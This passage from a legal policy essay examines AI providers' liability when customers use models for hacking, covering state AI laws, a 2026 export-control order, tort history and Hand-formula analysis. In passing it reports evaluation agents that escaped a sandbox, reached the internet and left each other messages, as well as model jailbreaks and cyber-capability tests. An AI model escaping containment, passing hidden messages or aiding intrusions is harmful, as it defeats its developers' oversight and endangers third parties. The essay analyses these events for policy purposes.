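A developer might also argue that a jailbroken model has not evaded anyone's control, because it was the customer who evaded the developer's rules and the model is doing what the customer wants. Courts would probably accept this reading, since the definition refers to a model that escapes control, not a person who misuses one.

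Most attacks would cause too little damage to pass the laws' $1 billion threshold anyway. The imagined hospital's loss would have to be more than 140 times larger. The laws count intangible property, so destroyed data might qualify, but a fall in a company's share price does not.

A human criminal's involvement does not by itself exclude an attack from the RAISE Act. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the final version dropped an earlier requirement that the harm be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. A developer whose model materially contributed to a disaster could be covered even though someone else also contributed. Ordinary hacking falls outside the Act because of the damage threshold combined with the requirement that nobody was meaningfully supervising the model.

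### Why California did not require a report on Hugging Face

SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI did not have to report the attack to the state, partly because the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation the company was running. The text of the law better supports a simpler explanation that KQED also mentions, which is that nobody was hurt and the damage was not catastrophic.

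Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

| Kind of incident | Does the Hugging Face attack fit? |
|---|---|
| Someone gets at a model's weights without permission, causing death or injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk causes actual harm | No, because the damage was far too small |
| A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
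| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | Possibly |

The exception for evaluations appears only in the fourth category and covers only tests designed to bring out that kind of deception. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. A regulator could argue that the agents got around OpenAI's controls when they used the software store to reach the internet and leave each other messages. OpenAI's best reply would be that the agents exploited technical flaws without deceiving anyone at the company.

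New York and Illinois use the same four categories, so a similar attack in 2027 would probably not require a report there either. Their shorter deadlines apply only to incidents that fit one of those categories.

OpenAI told law enforcement and other authorities about the attack and published its own account, but the public depended on the company's willingness to publish. KQED points out that California requires companies to disclose data breaches, while no similar rule requires AI developers to disclose publicly that their models have escaped. A company in Hugging Face's position may therefore have to tell its customers about an attack that the attacking model's developer does not have to disclose publicly.

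Victims, like other members of the public, can submit incident reports through a confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The state must review reports from developers but need not review those from the public.

### Can victims use the state laws in court?

Only the state attorneys general can sue for penalties under these laws, though Illinois's emergency management agency can itself charge a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a required disclosure statement. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a violation does not give private parties a right to sue, and the Illinois bill has a similar clause. But all three laws preserve duties and remedies under other law, so the hospital could still sue for negligence.

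The hospital might then use the provider's framework as evidence. If the provider had promised in it that staff would review serious alerts within a day, and nobody read one for a week, the hospital could argue that the provider had fallen below its own standard. American courts sometimes treat a breach of a safety statute as negligence in itself, but normally only if the legislature meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The provider would reply that these laws are about catastrophes, and that a $7 million attack directed by a criminal is a different kind of harm.

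The RAISE Act also lets developers argue that someone else was responsible for a catastrophe. This does not conflict with California's AB 316, which stops a defendant from blaming the AI's autonomy but still lets it blame another person. A misuse case nearly always involves a criminal whom the developer can blame, so the hospital would gain little from either rule.

### The export-control order of June 2026

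The American government's strongest action over a provider's cyber safeguards relied on export controls rather than any of these laws. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to other countries, and American rules can treat giving such technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The order of June 12, 2026 barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led Anthropic to shut off both models.

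The government's grounds are known mainly from Anthropic. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak of Fable 5, and said the jailbreak gave users nothing they could not get from other public models.

Anthropic complied, but argued that one narrow jailbreak should not be enough reason to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It said applying this standard to every provider would essentially stop new releases. That seems right if the standard was that a model must have no jailbreaks, because the AI Security Institute has found weaknesses in every system it has tested. But the government did not publish its reasoning, so outsiders cannot tell whether this was its standard or whether it had other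 evidence.

The government lifted the order on June 30, after its researchers tested the safeguards. Riegler and colleagues report that the government attached conditions on detecting security risks, working on standards and reporting malicious activity. A hacked company could not enforce these conditions, because they concern Anthropic's dealings with the government. The favourable test results might even help Anthropic show a court that it had taken reasonable care.

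Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls. The order showed that the government could take a model off the market within hours, which none of the three state laws allows. But other providers could not learn from it how good their safeguards had to be. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. The European Commission's power to restrict a model is closer to that, because it is tied to duties that providers can read in advance.

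### Which safeguards does each law cover?

In the table below, "encouraged" means a law gives providers a reason to use a safeguard without requiring it. The Product Liability Directive does this by making providers pay for certain harm if their product is defective. The entries for the AI Act include the Code of Practice and apply to models with systemic risk.

| Safeguard | AI Act and Code | SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Product Liability Directive |
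|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing the risk of hacking | Required | Required only for catastrophic attacks without meaningful human oversight | Encouraged |
| Training models to refuse, and filtering requests | Encouraged, as examples of the safeguards a provider must choose from | Required only if the developer's own framework promises them | Encouraged |
| Giving the strongest abilities only to vetted customers | Encouraged, as an example | Required only if the framework promises it | Ignored |
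| Monitoring after release | Required, but the provider chooses the methods | Frameworks must explain how developers identify critical safety incidents | Encouraged while the provider controls the model |
| Closing attackers' accounts | Ignored | Ignored, unless the framework promises it | Ignored |
| Reporting incidents to the government | Required, within 2 to 15 days for signatories of the Code | Required for critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois | Ignored |
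| Outside checks | Independent evaluations normally required for signatories | Annual audits required in Illinois from 2028; California and New York require only an account of how developers use outside assessors | Ignored |
| Warning the victim | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |

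## Did duties rise as earlier industries matured?

The statutes leave most of the hospital's case to negligence law, under which a court asks what care was reasonable at the time. In other industries the answer has changed over the years. The history of railways, cars, aircraft, nuclear power and internet platforms supports only part of the common assumption that a young industry deserves some leniency and an older one should answer for more.

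An industry can mature in several ways, and they affect its duties differently:

| Part of maturity | What changes | Usual effect on what a company owes |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Accidents and research show what can go wrong | The company finds it harder to call the harm unforeseeable |
| Cost of precautions | Safety measures become cheaper and more reliable | Leaving them out becomes harder to justify |
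| Shared practice | Firms settle on common methods and write them down | Courts have something to compare the company with |
| Ability to pay | Firms grow, and insurers learn to price the risk | Compensation becomes affordable, though a company's wealth does not normally change what counts as reasonable care |
| Society's dependence | Many people come to rely on the product | It can go either way, because more people need protection but more would also suffer if liability drove the product off the market |

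These parts can change at different speeds. An industry may know about a danger for decades before anyone invents a cheap precaution, and its firms may grow rich before they agree on any safe practice. One part can also hold back another. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, notes that insurers need data on a risk to calculate accurate premiums, so even a rich industry may struggle to insure against a new danger.

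### The tugs without radios

In March 1928 two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, left Virginia for the north, each towing three barges of coal. The government was broadcasting weather forecasts twice a day. Four other tugs on the same route took shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater, and three of their captains later testified that they had heard the forecasts. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had no working radios and kept going. A gale caught them off New Jersey the next day, and two of the barges sank.

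The tugs' owner correctly argued that no law required tugs to carry radios. But in *The T.J. Hooper* (1931), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York said that what makes a vessel fit for sea changes with "advancing knowledge, experience, and the changed appliances of navigation". One witness said that 90% of coastal tugs had radios. The court took this as almost universal practice and held that the owner should have supplied them. Causation was easy to prove, because the captain of the *Montrose* admitted that he would certainly have taken shelter if he had heard the forecasts.

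In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the result, but Judge Learned Hand gave a different reason. In the extracts in Whitney's *Case brief*, Hand points out that most of the radios belonged to the crews and that only one company supplied them, so he found no general custom of equipping tugs with radios. He still held the owner responsible, because a suitable radio cost little, worked reasonably well and gave the barges a lot of protection. A whole trade, he wrote, "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", so courts ultimately decide what care requires. He later expressed his reasoning about cost and protection as a formula.

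The trial evidence suggests that most tugs carried a radio, even if few owners had paid for it. Hand only had to say that the tug owners who thought radios necessary were right and the others "too slack". People sometimes remember the case as a judge condemning an entire industry. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025), for example, describes going without a radio as common practice. Hand's remark about whole trades lagging behind went further than the case required, but it is the part that courts have relied on since.

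Custom is still good evidence of what care is reasonable. If most firms take a precaution, it is probably affordable, and people who know the work think it worth the trouble. If hardly any do, there may be a practical problem that a judge has overlooked. But firms also save money by skipping precautions that mainly benefit outsiders, and a whole industry can do this at once. The coal's owners, for instance, had contracts with the barge company but apparently none with the tug company, so they had no say in whether the tugs carried radios.

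Towing was an old trade in 1928, and sailors had always known about gales. The owner's duty grew because others had invented radio and the government had begun to broadcast forecasts. So a duty can rise quickly when a precaution becomes cheap, even if nothing else about the industry has changed.

### How a standard gains legal force

*An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) describes how courts come to rely on standards as a technology ages. The paper defines a standard as any agreed way of doing something, whether an informal custom, a company's own policy or an official code.

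At first, firms try many designs and keep what they learn to themselves. Courts then have little to rely on except expert witnesses and comparisons with older technologies, and they occasionally impose strict liability because nobody understands the risk well. Later, good practices emerge, trade associations and insurers write them down, and experts start citing them in court. Finally, contracts, insurance policies and regulations incorporate the standards. A company that ignores a standard at this stage will usually have to explain why it was not careless.

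X-rays went through the early part of this process unusually fast. Wilhelm Röntgen demonstrated them in 1895, and many doctors at first saw them as an interesting toy. Within two years, American courts were accepting X-ray pictures as evidence in injury cases. Surgeons were soon advised to take X-rays in difficult cases, if only to protect themselves against lawsuits. The threat of liability therefore helped create the medical standard that courts later applied.

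Hurwitz and Lu acknowledge that their view of when standards usually become legally important is partly intuition. Their survey covers only how courts treat existing standards. They searched a legal database for phrases such as "industry standard" and found 107 relevant cases. They prepared summaries, had ChatGPT look for further patterns and draft the findings, and then revised the draft. The sample is too small for statistics and excludes unreported cases. One footnote seems to combine two cases under one name, so the details need checking. The main findings are more reliable because they agree with the Restatements of Torts.

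In most of the cases, courts treated a company's compliance with a standard, or its failure to comply, as evidence that did not automatically decide whether the company was liable. They often argued about whether a particular standard applied at all. For example, a rule written for employers might be weak evidence of what a manufacturer should have done.

Two of the cases concern what a later standard can prove about an earlier time. In *Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002), the Mississippi Supreme Court held that an engineering standard published in 1975 could not by itself prove what the industry had known in 1974. But in *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008), a federal appeals court let an injured person's experts use a later standard to show that a safer design had been feasible earlier. A later standard may therefore help a victim show that a precaution was possible, even when it cannot show that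 the company should have known about the precaution.

Legislatures can give standards more force than this. In Texas, a carmaker that met the relevant federal safety standard is presumed not liable, though the victim can rebut the presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate. A Michigan law, since repealed, generally protected drug companies from liability altogether if the government had approved the drug.

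Choi suggested that courts might defer to AI developers' accepted practices as they do to doctors'. Hurwitz and Lu doubt courts will, because doctors belong to a licensed profession that can discipline its members, and AI engineers do not. They add that custom deserves respect mainly because it reflects long experience, which a new industry has not had time to gain.

### Railways and cars

Railways produced some of the first modern accident cases, and the rules could be harsh to victims. Marquette Lawyer (2022) traces one such rule, contributory negligence, to a New York case of 1839. Under it, an injured person who was even slightly at fault recovered nothing.

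Historians disagree about whether judges made such rules to help industry. In *The Transformation of American Law* (1977), Morton Horwitz argued that judges had replaced stricter rules with negligence, which in effect made injured people subsidise economic growth. Gary Schwartz replied in 1981 after reading nineteenth-century appeals from California and New Hampshire. He found that judges there had often held railways to high standards and had been lenient about victims' own mistakes. Evidence from two states can't settle the question for the whole country, and reports of appeals leave out everyone who never sued. But Schwartz's evidence gives good reason to doubt that American courts generally went easy on railways because they were new.

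The later history of railways is clearer. Workers used to join railway cars by stepping between them, and many lost fingers or were killed before automatic couplers made this unnecessary. A trade association, the Master Car Builders, agreed on technical standards for couplers and brakes, and in 1893 Congress passed a law requiring automatic couplers. In 1908 the US Supreme Court held that a railway had to meet the law's equipment rules no matter how careful it had been, so the duty for this equipment became stricter as well as more definite.

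Carmakers' duty to protect people in a crash came later than their duty to build cars carefully. After *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), courts regularly held carmakers liable for carelessly built cars, including to people who had not bought the car from them. But many judges thought a carmaker had no duty to make a crash survivable if the car had not caused it.

In *Evans v. General Motors Corporation* (1966), a man had died when another car hit the side of his Chevrolet station wagon, and his widow argued that the frame should have had side rails. The majority of the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit held that General Motors had no duty to add them, because a car's intended purpose did not include collisions. The majority reasoned that General Motors also knew people might drive into water, but nobody expected it to fit cars with pontoons. It left the question of whether to require safer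 cars to the legislature.

Judge Kiley dissented. More than 45,000 people a year were dying on American roads, and General Motors had advertised the protective side rails on its 1959 Oldsmobile. The company could hardly deny that it knew about the danger or that a precaution existed.

Two years later another federal court, the Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit, agreed with his approach in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968). Erling Larsen had been driving a Chevrolet Corvair when a head-on collision pushed the steering column into his head. General Motors again argued that cars were not meant to crash. The court called this view "much too narrow and unrealistic", citing an estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars were at some time involved in an accident that injured or killed someone. The court held that carmakers did not have to build an accident-proof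 car, but since crashes were inevitable, they had to take reasonable care to limit the injuries, judged by the state of the art.

In *Dreisonstok v. Volkswagenwerk* (1974), the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit described these as two rival rules and named *Larsen* as the main authority for the second. The court accepted the duty but decided that Volkswagen had met it, since a small van with its seats at the front could not protect people's legs as well as an ordinary car. The Seventh Circuit abandoned *Evans* in 1977.

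The basic facts barely changed between *Evans* and *Larsen*. Carmakers already knew about crashes and could build safer cars, but the courts disagreed about whether that knowledge created a duty. Public pressure did grow between the two cases, and Congress passed a federal car safety law a few months after *Evans*. The law and the federal standards that followed gave courts a clearer picture of what a reasonably safe car should include.

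Liability for defective products became stricter in the same period. Marquette Lawyer dates the adoption of strict products liability to between 1920 and 1970, by which time carmaking was an established industry. But scholars dispute how much its founders meant it to cover. Pushaw, a law professor, defends the view that they meant it to cover only manufacturing defects, such as a badly made wheel. If he is right, they did not mean it to cover design choices, which courts still often judge by a standard close to negligence.

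### Aviation

Aviation law started out strict and became less so. Early aircraft sometimes fell on people who had nothing to do with flying. A model state law of 1922, which about twenty states adopted, made the owner pay for damage on the ground even if no one had been careless. Hurwitz and Lu call this the standard example of strict liability for a technology whose risks people did not yet understand.

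Most states later moved to negligence. In *Crosby v. Cox Aircraft* (1987), a plane had crash-landed on a man's garage, and the Washington Supreme Court held that he had to prove negligence. Flying was common and much safer by then, so the judges no longer thought flying belonged with activities such as blasting.

The care expected of aviation companies grew over the same period. Kierans and colleagues describe a standard, DO-178C, that requires makers of flight software to document their work throughout the software's life so that regulators can check it. They argue that such rules have helped innovation by making liability more predictable, though nobody can observe how aviation would have developed without them. An aviation company today must follow far more safety rules than one in 1925, but if it follows them all and a plane still hits a garage, in most states it does not have to pay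 the owner for the damage.

### Early protection that lasted

Nuclear power received special treatment from the start. In the 1950s private insurers would cover only a small part of what a reactor accident might cost, and companies were unwilling to build reactors without more protection. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 therefore limited how much the industry would have to pay for an accident. Kierans and colleagues say the limit was set at the most insurance the industry could get. Congress meant the arrangement to last ten years but has renewed it repeatedly, most recently in 2024 for another 40 years.

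The Act burdens the industry as well as protecting it. Since 1966, reactor operators have had to give up certain defences after a serious accident, including the argument that they were not careless. Victims can therefore receive compensation without proving fault, but only up to the limit. Owners of large reactors must also contribute to a shared fund after an accident, and this has raised the limit to more than $16 billion. But Kierans and colleagues point out that capping liability does not limit the harm an accident can cause.

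Congress protected internet services in 1996, when few people used them. A New York court had recently ruled that an online service that removed some offensive posts could be treated as the publisher of those it left up. That legal risk gave services a reason not to moderate at all. Section 230 removed the risk, and Congress said it also wanted the young internet to keep growing with little regulation.

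In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user posted advertisements for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing, and listed Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran had nothing to do with the advertisements, but he received a great deal of abuse and death threats. He told America Online, but more advertisements appeared. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected the company from liability even after it knew about the posts.

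Internet companies have since become some of the richest in the world, and they can detect harmful posts far more cheaply than in 1997. The industry has matured greatly, judged by its knowledge, precautions and ability to pay, but Congress has made only limited exceptions to Section 230, notably one for sex trafficking in 2018.

### Why liability did not always become stricter

As an industry matures, its knowledge improves, precautions get cheaper and companies develop shared practices. A company then has to do more to meet the standard of reasonable care, and it can tell more easily what that standard requires. The histories of railways, cars and aviation all fit this pattern.

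Whether a careful company must also pay for harm is a separate question, and society's dependence on the product seems to affect it more. Courts stopped treating aviation as abnormally dangerous partly because so many people flew. Congress protected nuclear power and internet services from liability because it wanted more of them. By the time they were established, companies and customers relied on that protection.

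How easily a duty can rise also depends on whether judges or legislators set it. Judges can adjust reasonable care one case at a time, as Hand did with radios, but a limit written into a statute normally stays until a legislature changes it, however much the industry has changed. This may explain why the two industries that Congress protected early kept much of their protection, while carmakers lost the protection that judges had given them. The explanation is plausible but not established, because it rests on a few industries in one country.

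An industry's growth can also move responsibility from makers to users. Lior expects this to happen with AI agents: the developer has the most control over what an agent does in the early stages, but as agents spread, courts may more often hold the businesses that run them responsible.

### When a user causes the harm

Most of these cases involve accidents, not someone using a product to attack a stranger, so they are an imperfect guide to hacking. The tugs ran into a storm, and Larsen was hurt in a collision. A few cases are more like hacking.

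In *Schemel v. General Motors Corporation* (1967), a reckless driver had hit another car at very high speed, and the injured man argued that General Motors should not have sold a car that could go so fast. Nothing was wrong with the brakes or the steering. The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit relied on *Evans* and held that the company had no duty to guard against this misuse.

Courts may now be more open to such a claim. In *Maynard v. Snapchat* (2022), a driver hit another car while allegedly speeding to record her speed with a Snapchat feature. The company argued that it owed the people in that car no duty because the driver had deliberately misused its product. Georgia's highest court disagreed, holding that a manufacturer must take reasonable care to design against foreseeable risks, which can include deliberate misuse by someone else.

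Kierans and colleagues report that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by outsiders if the operators' own security was inadequate. They think AI companies should likewise answer for misuse. But a reactor is a guarded site with a small number of authorised staff, whereas an AI provider offers its models to millions of people.

Airlines also invite the public in, and the attacks of September 11, 2001 are a closer comparison. The hijackers were paying passengers, and many of their victims were people on the ground who had no contract with any airline. In 2003 a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss the ground victims' negligence claims. He reasoned that airlines controlled who and what came aboard and, after decades of hijackings, could foresee that a hijacked plane might crash and kill people below. The duty was to screen passengers with reasonable care, so the victims still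 had to prove that the airlines were careless.

Aviation was a mature industry by then. The airlines knew about hijacking, routinely screened passengers and carried a great deal of insurance. But the country also depended on them. Within two weeks of the attacks, long before the judge's ruling, Congress had limited the airlines' liability to the amount of their insurance and set up a public fund to compensate victims.

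## Should AI providers' duties rise with maturity?

By 2001 airlines had decades of experience with hijacking. AI providers published their first detailed accounts of large hacking campaigns by customers only in 2025. The argument for expecting more of them as their industry matures has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Precautions against misuse become cheaper.
2. Providers find it easier to foresee attacks by their customers.
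3. Models become more capable, so attackers can do more harm with them.
4. Providers become rich enough to compensate victims or buy insurance.
5. So providers should owe more to the people their customers attack.

### Are the premises true of AI?

Providers don't publish what their safeguards cost, so the best evidence that safeguards are getting cheaper is indirect and comes from the price of running AI models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model that came out about five months later and was about as good at short hacking tasks. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. The classifiers that screen requests are AI models too, so they have probably also become cheaper to run.

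Lower prices also help attackers, and providers' total spending on safeguards may still be rising. Anthropic doubled its safeguards staff before it released Fable 5. Filters have more to block when a model is more capable, and each request they wrongly block burdens an honest customer. It is therefore safer to claim that a particular precaution, such as a classifier of a given quality, gets cheaper than to claim that safeguards as a whole do. The narrower claim is enough to apply the Hand formula, which deals with one precaution at a time.

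The evidence on foreseeability is much stronger. After the campaigns of 2025 and the test break-ins of 2026, no leading provider could credibly say that it did not expect customers to use its models for hacking. But foreseeability can't keep rising forever. Once a provider knows that a kind of attack is likely, it can no longer claim ignorance, and later discoveries matter mainly when they reveal something specific, such as a new jailbreak.

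Models' hacking capability has clearly risen. AISI has tested it since 2023 and saw some of the largest jumps so far in April 2026. Rescorla thinks AI currently favours attackers over defenders and may do so for some time. But rapid progress is at least as typical of a young industry as of a mature one. If capability is the reason for expecting more of providers, we could expect more of them now, without waiting for the industry to mature.

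The premise about money is the least relevant to how careful a provider should be, because reasonable care doesn't normally depend on wealth. But wealth affects whether the threat of a lawsuit works. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer facing a bill larger than it can pay may "gamble for resurrection", taking further risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. The threat of a second lawsuit also does little to deter a company that the first would bankrupt. Liability therefore works better on companies with a lot to lose.

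### What happens to the Hand formula?

In the earlier example, a $4 million check stopped 30% of a provider's 20 expected intrusions and saved $6 million. Suppose that a few years later the check costs $1 million, and the provider expects 60 intrusions because more criminals use more capable models. The check still stops 30%, or 18 intrusions, so it saves $18 million.

Leaving out the check was already negligent, but now the case against the provider is overwhelming. Leaving out even much more expensive checks would be negligent, as long as they would prevent more harm than they cost. The law is the same, but the provider has to do more because reasonable care depends on costs and risks, which have changed.

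The four premises therefore imply that providers should "owe more" in the sense of taking more precautions. Requiring a careful provider to compensate the victims of the other 42 intrusions would need the separate arguments for strict liability.

Even the demand for more precautions depends on an assumption, which is that stopping an attacker prevents the attack. Suppose that 95% of the attackers the check stops can switch to an equally good open-weight model and succeed with that. The check then prevents only 5% of the $18 million loss, or $0.9 million:

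| | Earlier example | Some years later | Some years later, if 95% can switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected intrusions | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Intrusions the check stops | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| Stopped attackers who succeed another way | 0 | 0 | 17.1 |
| Loss the check prevents | $6 million | $18 million | $0.9 million |
| Cost of the check | $4 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Is it negligent to leave it out? | Yes | Yes | No |

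Maturity can thus remove a duty as well as create one. Although the provider has a cheaper precaution and faces three times as many attacks, it no longer has to take the precaution, because somebody else has published a substitute for its model.

The result depends heavily on the figures, though. The provider could leave out the expensive check if more than a third of the attackers switched to another model, but it could leave out the cheap one only if more than 94% switched and did just as much damage with the other model. If switching reduced the average loss by even $6,000 per attack, perhaps because a victim noticed the intrusion a little sooner, the cheap check would be worth its cost again. A provider that wants to rely on switching needs good evidence that the other model is a nearly perfect substitute.

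### How good are the open-weight substitutes?

AISI found in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best hosted ones at hacking. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) had argued in June that freely available models had caught up and that restricting the best hosted ones was pointless, which was premature for hacking.

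AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The testers also asked models to write exploits for 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The best American models managed to run code of their choosing on the target in about 20 cases, and K3 never did. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so these figures show that in August an attacker who had got past those safeguards would have lost a lot of capability by switching to K3.

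By December he would have lost much less. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published the weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted June model, on new simulated networks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed the attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Each successful Kimi attack cost about $42. Kimi did not refuse any of AISI's tasks, so the testers did not need a jailbreak.

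Ten attempts are too few to rank two such similar models, and the networks had no human defenders. Still, the results suggest that refusals by American providers will not keep this level of ability away from criminals. Few criminals could have used Mythos 5, which is restricted, so K3.1 Pro may be the most useful hacking model many of them have had.

But it does not replace today's best hosted models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have beaten AISI's hardest network, which neither Kimi nor Mythos 5 could beat. Martin quotes an assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that open-weight models will probably reach this level in 2027.

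Estimates of the gap depend on how researchers measure it. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the gap in general ability has averaged four months since January 2026, after an earlier estimate of three. *How far behind are open models* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, which may make open-weight models look better than they are. AISI's result for K3.1 Pro is more convincing in this respect because the networks were new.

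Nobody has measured how many attackers would switch. Some criminals stole API keys to use Claude in 2026 even though they could have downloaded an open-weight model. This suggests they thought Claude was better, although a stolen key also saved them money and K3.1 Pro did not exist yet. My example's 95% therefore looks too high for a provider's newest model. It may be about right for a hosted model that is no more capable than K3.1 Pro.

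A company may also still be able to detect an attacker who switches. K3.1 Pro has about three trillion parameters, and few criminals own enough hardware to run it. Many would have to rent the hardware from a hosting company, which could watch for attacks just as Anthropic or OpenAI can. If hosts took reasonable care too, fewer attackers could switch successfully.

The developer of an open-weight model can also take precautions before release. Moonshot removed hacking-related data from K3.1 Pro's training, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The model scored 81.0% on the company's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The filtered model was still better at hacking than its predecessor.

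An attacker blocked by one provider can switch to another model. This weakens the case for blocking attackers much more than the case for warning victims, because a warning helps the victim no matter which model the attacker uses next.

### Should duties be strict from the start?

Waiting for an industry to mature before imposing strict duties makes sense if early mistakes are small and everyone has time to learn from them. People who want strict duties immediately doubt that these conditions hold for AI. They say that capability is growing faster than safeguards, that some harm is permanent, and that lenient rules are hard to tighten later.

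The claim about speed is hard to test, because nobody measures capability and safeguards on the same scale. Safeguards have improved a great deal, but none has yet kept AISI's experts out, and the models behind them have become capable of attacking whole networks. Even if safeguards are improving as fast as capability, each safeguard failure can now lead to more damage.

The claim about permanence is true of some harm. Nobody can make stolen medical records secret again, and AISI says that publishing the weights of a model with strong hacking abilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". But compensation doesn't undo permanent harm, so permanence is a better argument for requiring tests and safeguards before release than for making a careful company pay afterwards, except to the extent that the fear of paying makes companies more careful.

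The worry about lenient rules has some historical support, since nuclear operators and internet platforms kept much of their early protection. Something similar could happen with AI, because banks and hospitals are already building services on zero data retention. The more they depend on it, the more they will resist a rule that requires providers to keep records. Strict rules may be easier to relax than lenient ones are to tighten, and aviation's were relaxed. But courts can see the victims of a lenient rule more easily than the useful products a strict one kept off the market.

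These points are a good reason to demand serious precautions now, but a weaker reason to impose strict liability, which would also discourage the security work that could reduce the danger.

### Should duties stay modest?

The opposite view is that heavy duties would protect large providers from competition while doing little for victims. AI Frontiers notes that large AI companies have compliance teams, while smaller ones may struggle even to keep track of different state laws. It also warns of "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork instead of improving safety.

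This objection is stronger against paperwork than against reasonable care. Rescorla puts the cost of training a model at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, so few developers of the most capable models are small by ordinary standards. The Hand formula also allows somewhat for size. Suppose a small provider expects only two intrusions a year and the check costs it $1 million, the same as it costs a large provider. The check would prevent only $600,000 in expected losses, so the small provider could reasonably leave it out. Criminals might then move to the small provider, but that would raise the expected losses until the provider needed the check.

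Privacy is a more serious problem. A provider can look for attackers only by examining what its customers do, and nearly all of those customers are innocent. A stricter duty would give it a reason to read and keep more of their conversations. Software that reports only the type and severity of an alert would help, though staff may still need to see the conversation before they close an account or warn a victim.

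Defenders could lose help too, as Hugging Face did when hosted models refused to analyse the attack on it. On December 8, 2026, Anthropic announced a ban on codebreaking with Claude that will apply to every customer. Criminals will lose Claude's help, but so will people who look for weaknesses in encryption so that others can repair them. Martin reports that the decision followed accounts of pressure from the National Security Agency, so fear of lawsuits does not appear to have caused it. But a provider worried about lawsuits may impose a similar ban.

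Another question is who should decide what is reasonable. Fathom, a group that promotes private verification of AI companies, says a juror would struggle to judge whether a company chose sensible tests and safeguards ten years earlier. By then, it argues, the field will have changed so much that the verdict will tell companies little about what to do next. This is probably right about the choice between two kinds of classifier, but it is less convincing about an alert that nobody read for a week, which a jury could still easily understand ten years later.

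Courts can consider most of these costs when deciding what care is reasonable, and none of them justifies ignoring an attack the provider has already detected.

### Could duties fall once defences improve?

A third view is that providers should do a lot now and less later. AI models can find flaws for defenders as well as attackers. If software companies used them to repair most flaws before release, and organisations installed the repairs quickly, a criminal with a powerful model would have much less to exploit. The months before open-weight models catch up would then be what AISI calls "preparation time" for defenders.

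The formula supports this too. If better defences cut the expected intrusions from 60 to three, a check that stopped 30% of them would save $0.9 million, which is less than its $1 million cost. Ramakrishnan makes a similar argument about releasing models. To support it, he cites a US government agency that describes a general consensus among security experts that open security tools do more good than harm.

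If Rescorla is right that attackers still have the advantage, it is too early to relax providers' duties on this ground. Defences will also improve unevenly, since a bank can repair a flaw overnight while a small clinic may run old software for years. Criminals can seek out such clinics, so the number of attacks may fall much less than the average quality of defences would suggest. A provider that wants to drop a precaution should have to show that fewer attacks by its customers are succeeding, not merely that good defensive tools exist.

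### Would stricter duties discourage companies from looking for risks?

The argument for rising duties assumes that companies keep learning about the dangers of their models. Ramakrishnan warns that liability gives them a reason not to, because their own reports can be used as evidence against them. If a report shows that a company knew of a danger and released the model anyway, a victim might obtain punitive damages as well as compensation.

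Makers of chemicals and other dangerous products are also tempted not to look for problems. Ramakrishnan thinks this temptation matters more in AI, because most of the expertise is inside the companies and regulators do less to make them look. Society could lose work like Anthropic's search of its old test runs, which uncovered break-ins that two of the victims had not noticed. A company that cared only about avoiding lawsuits would have been better off not searching.

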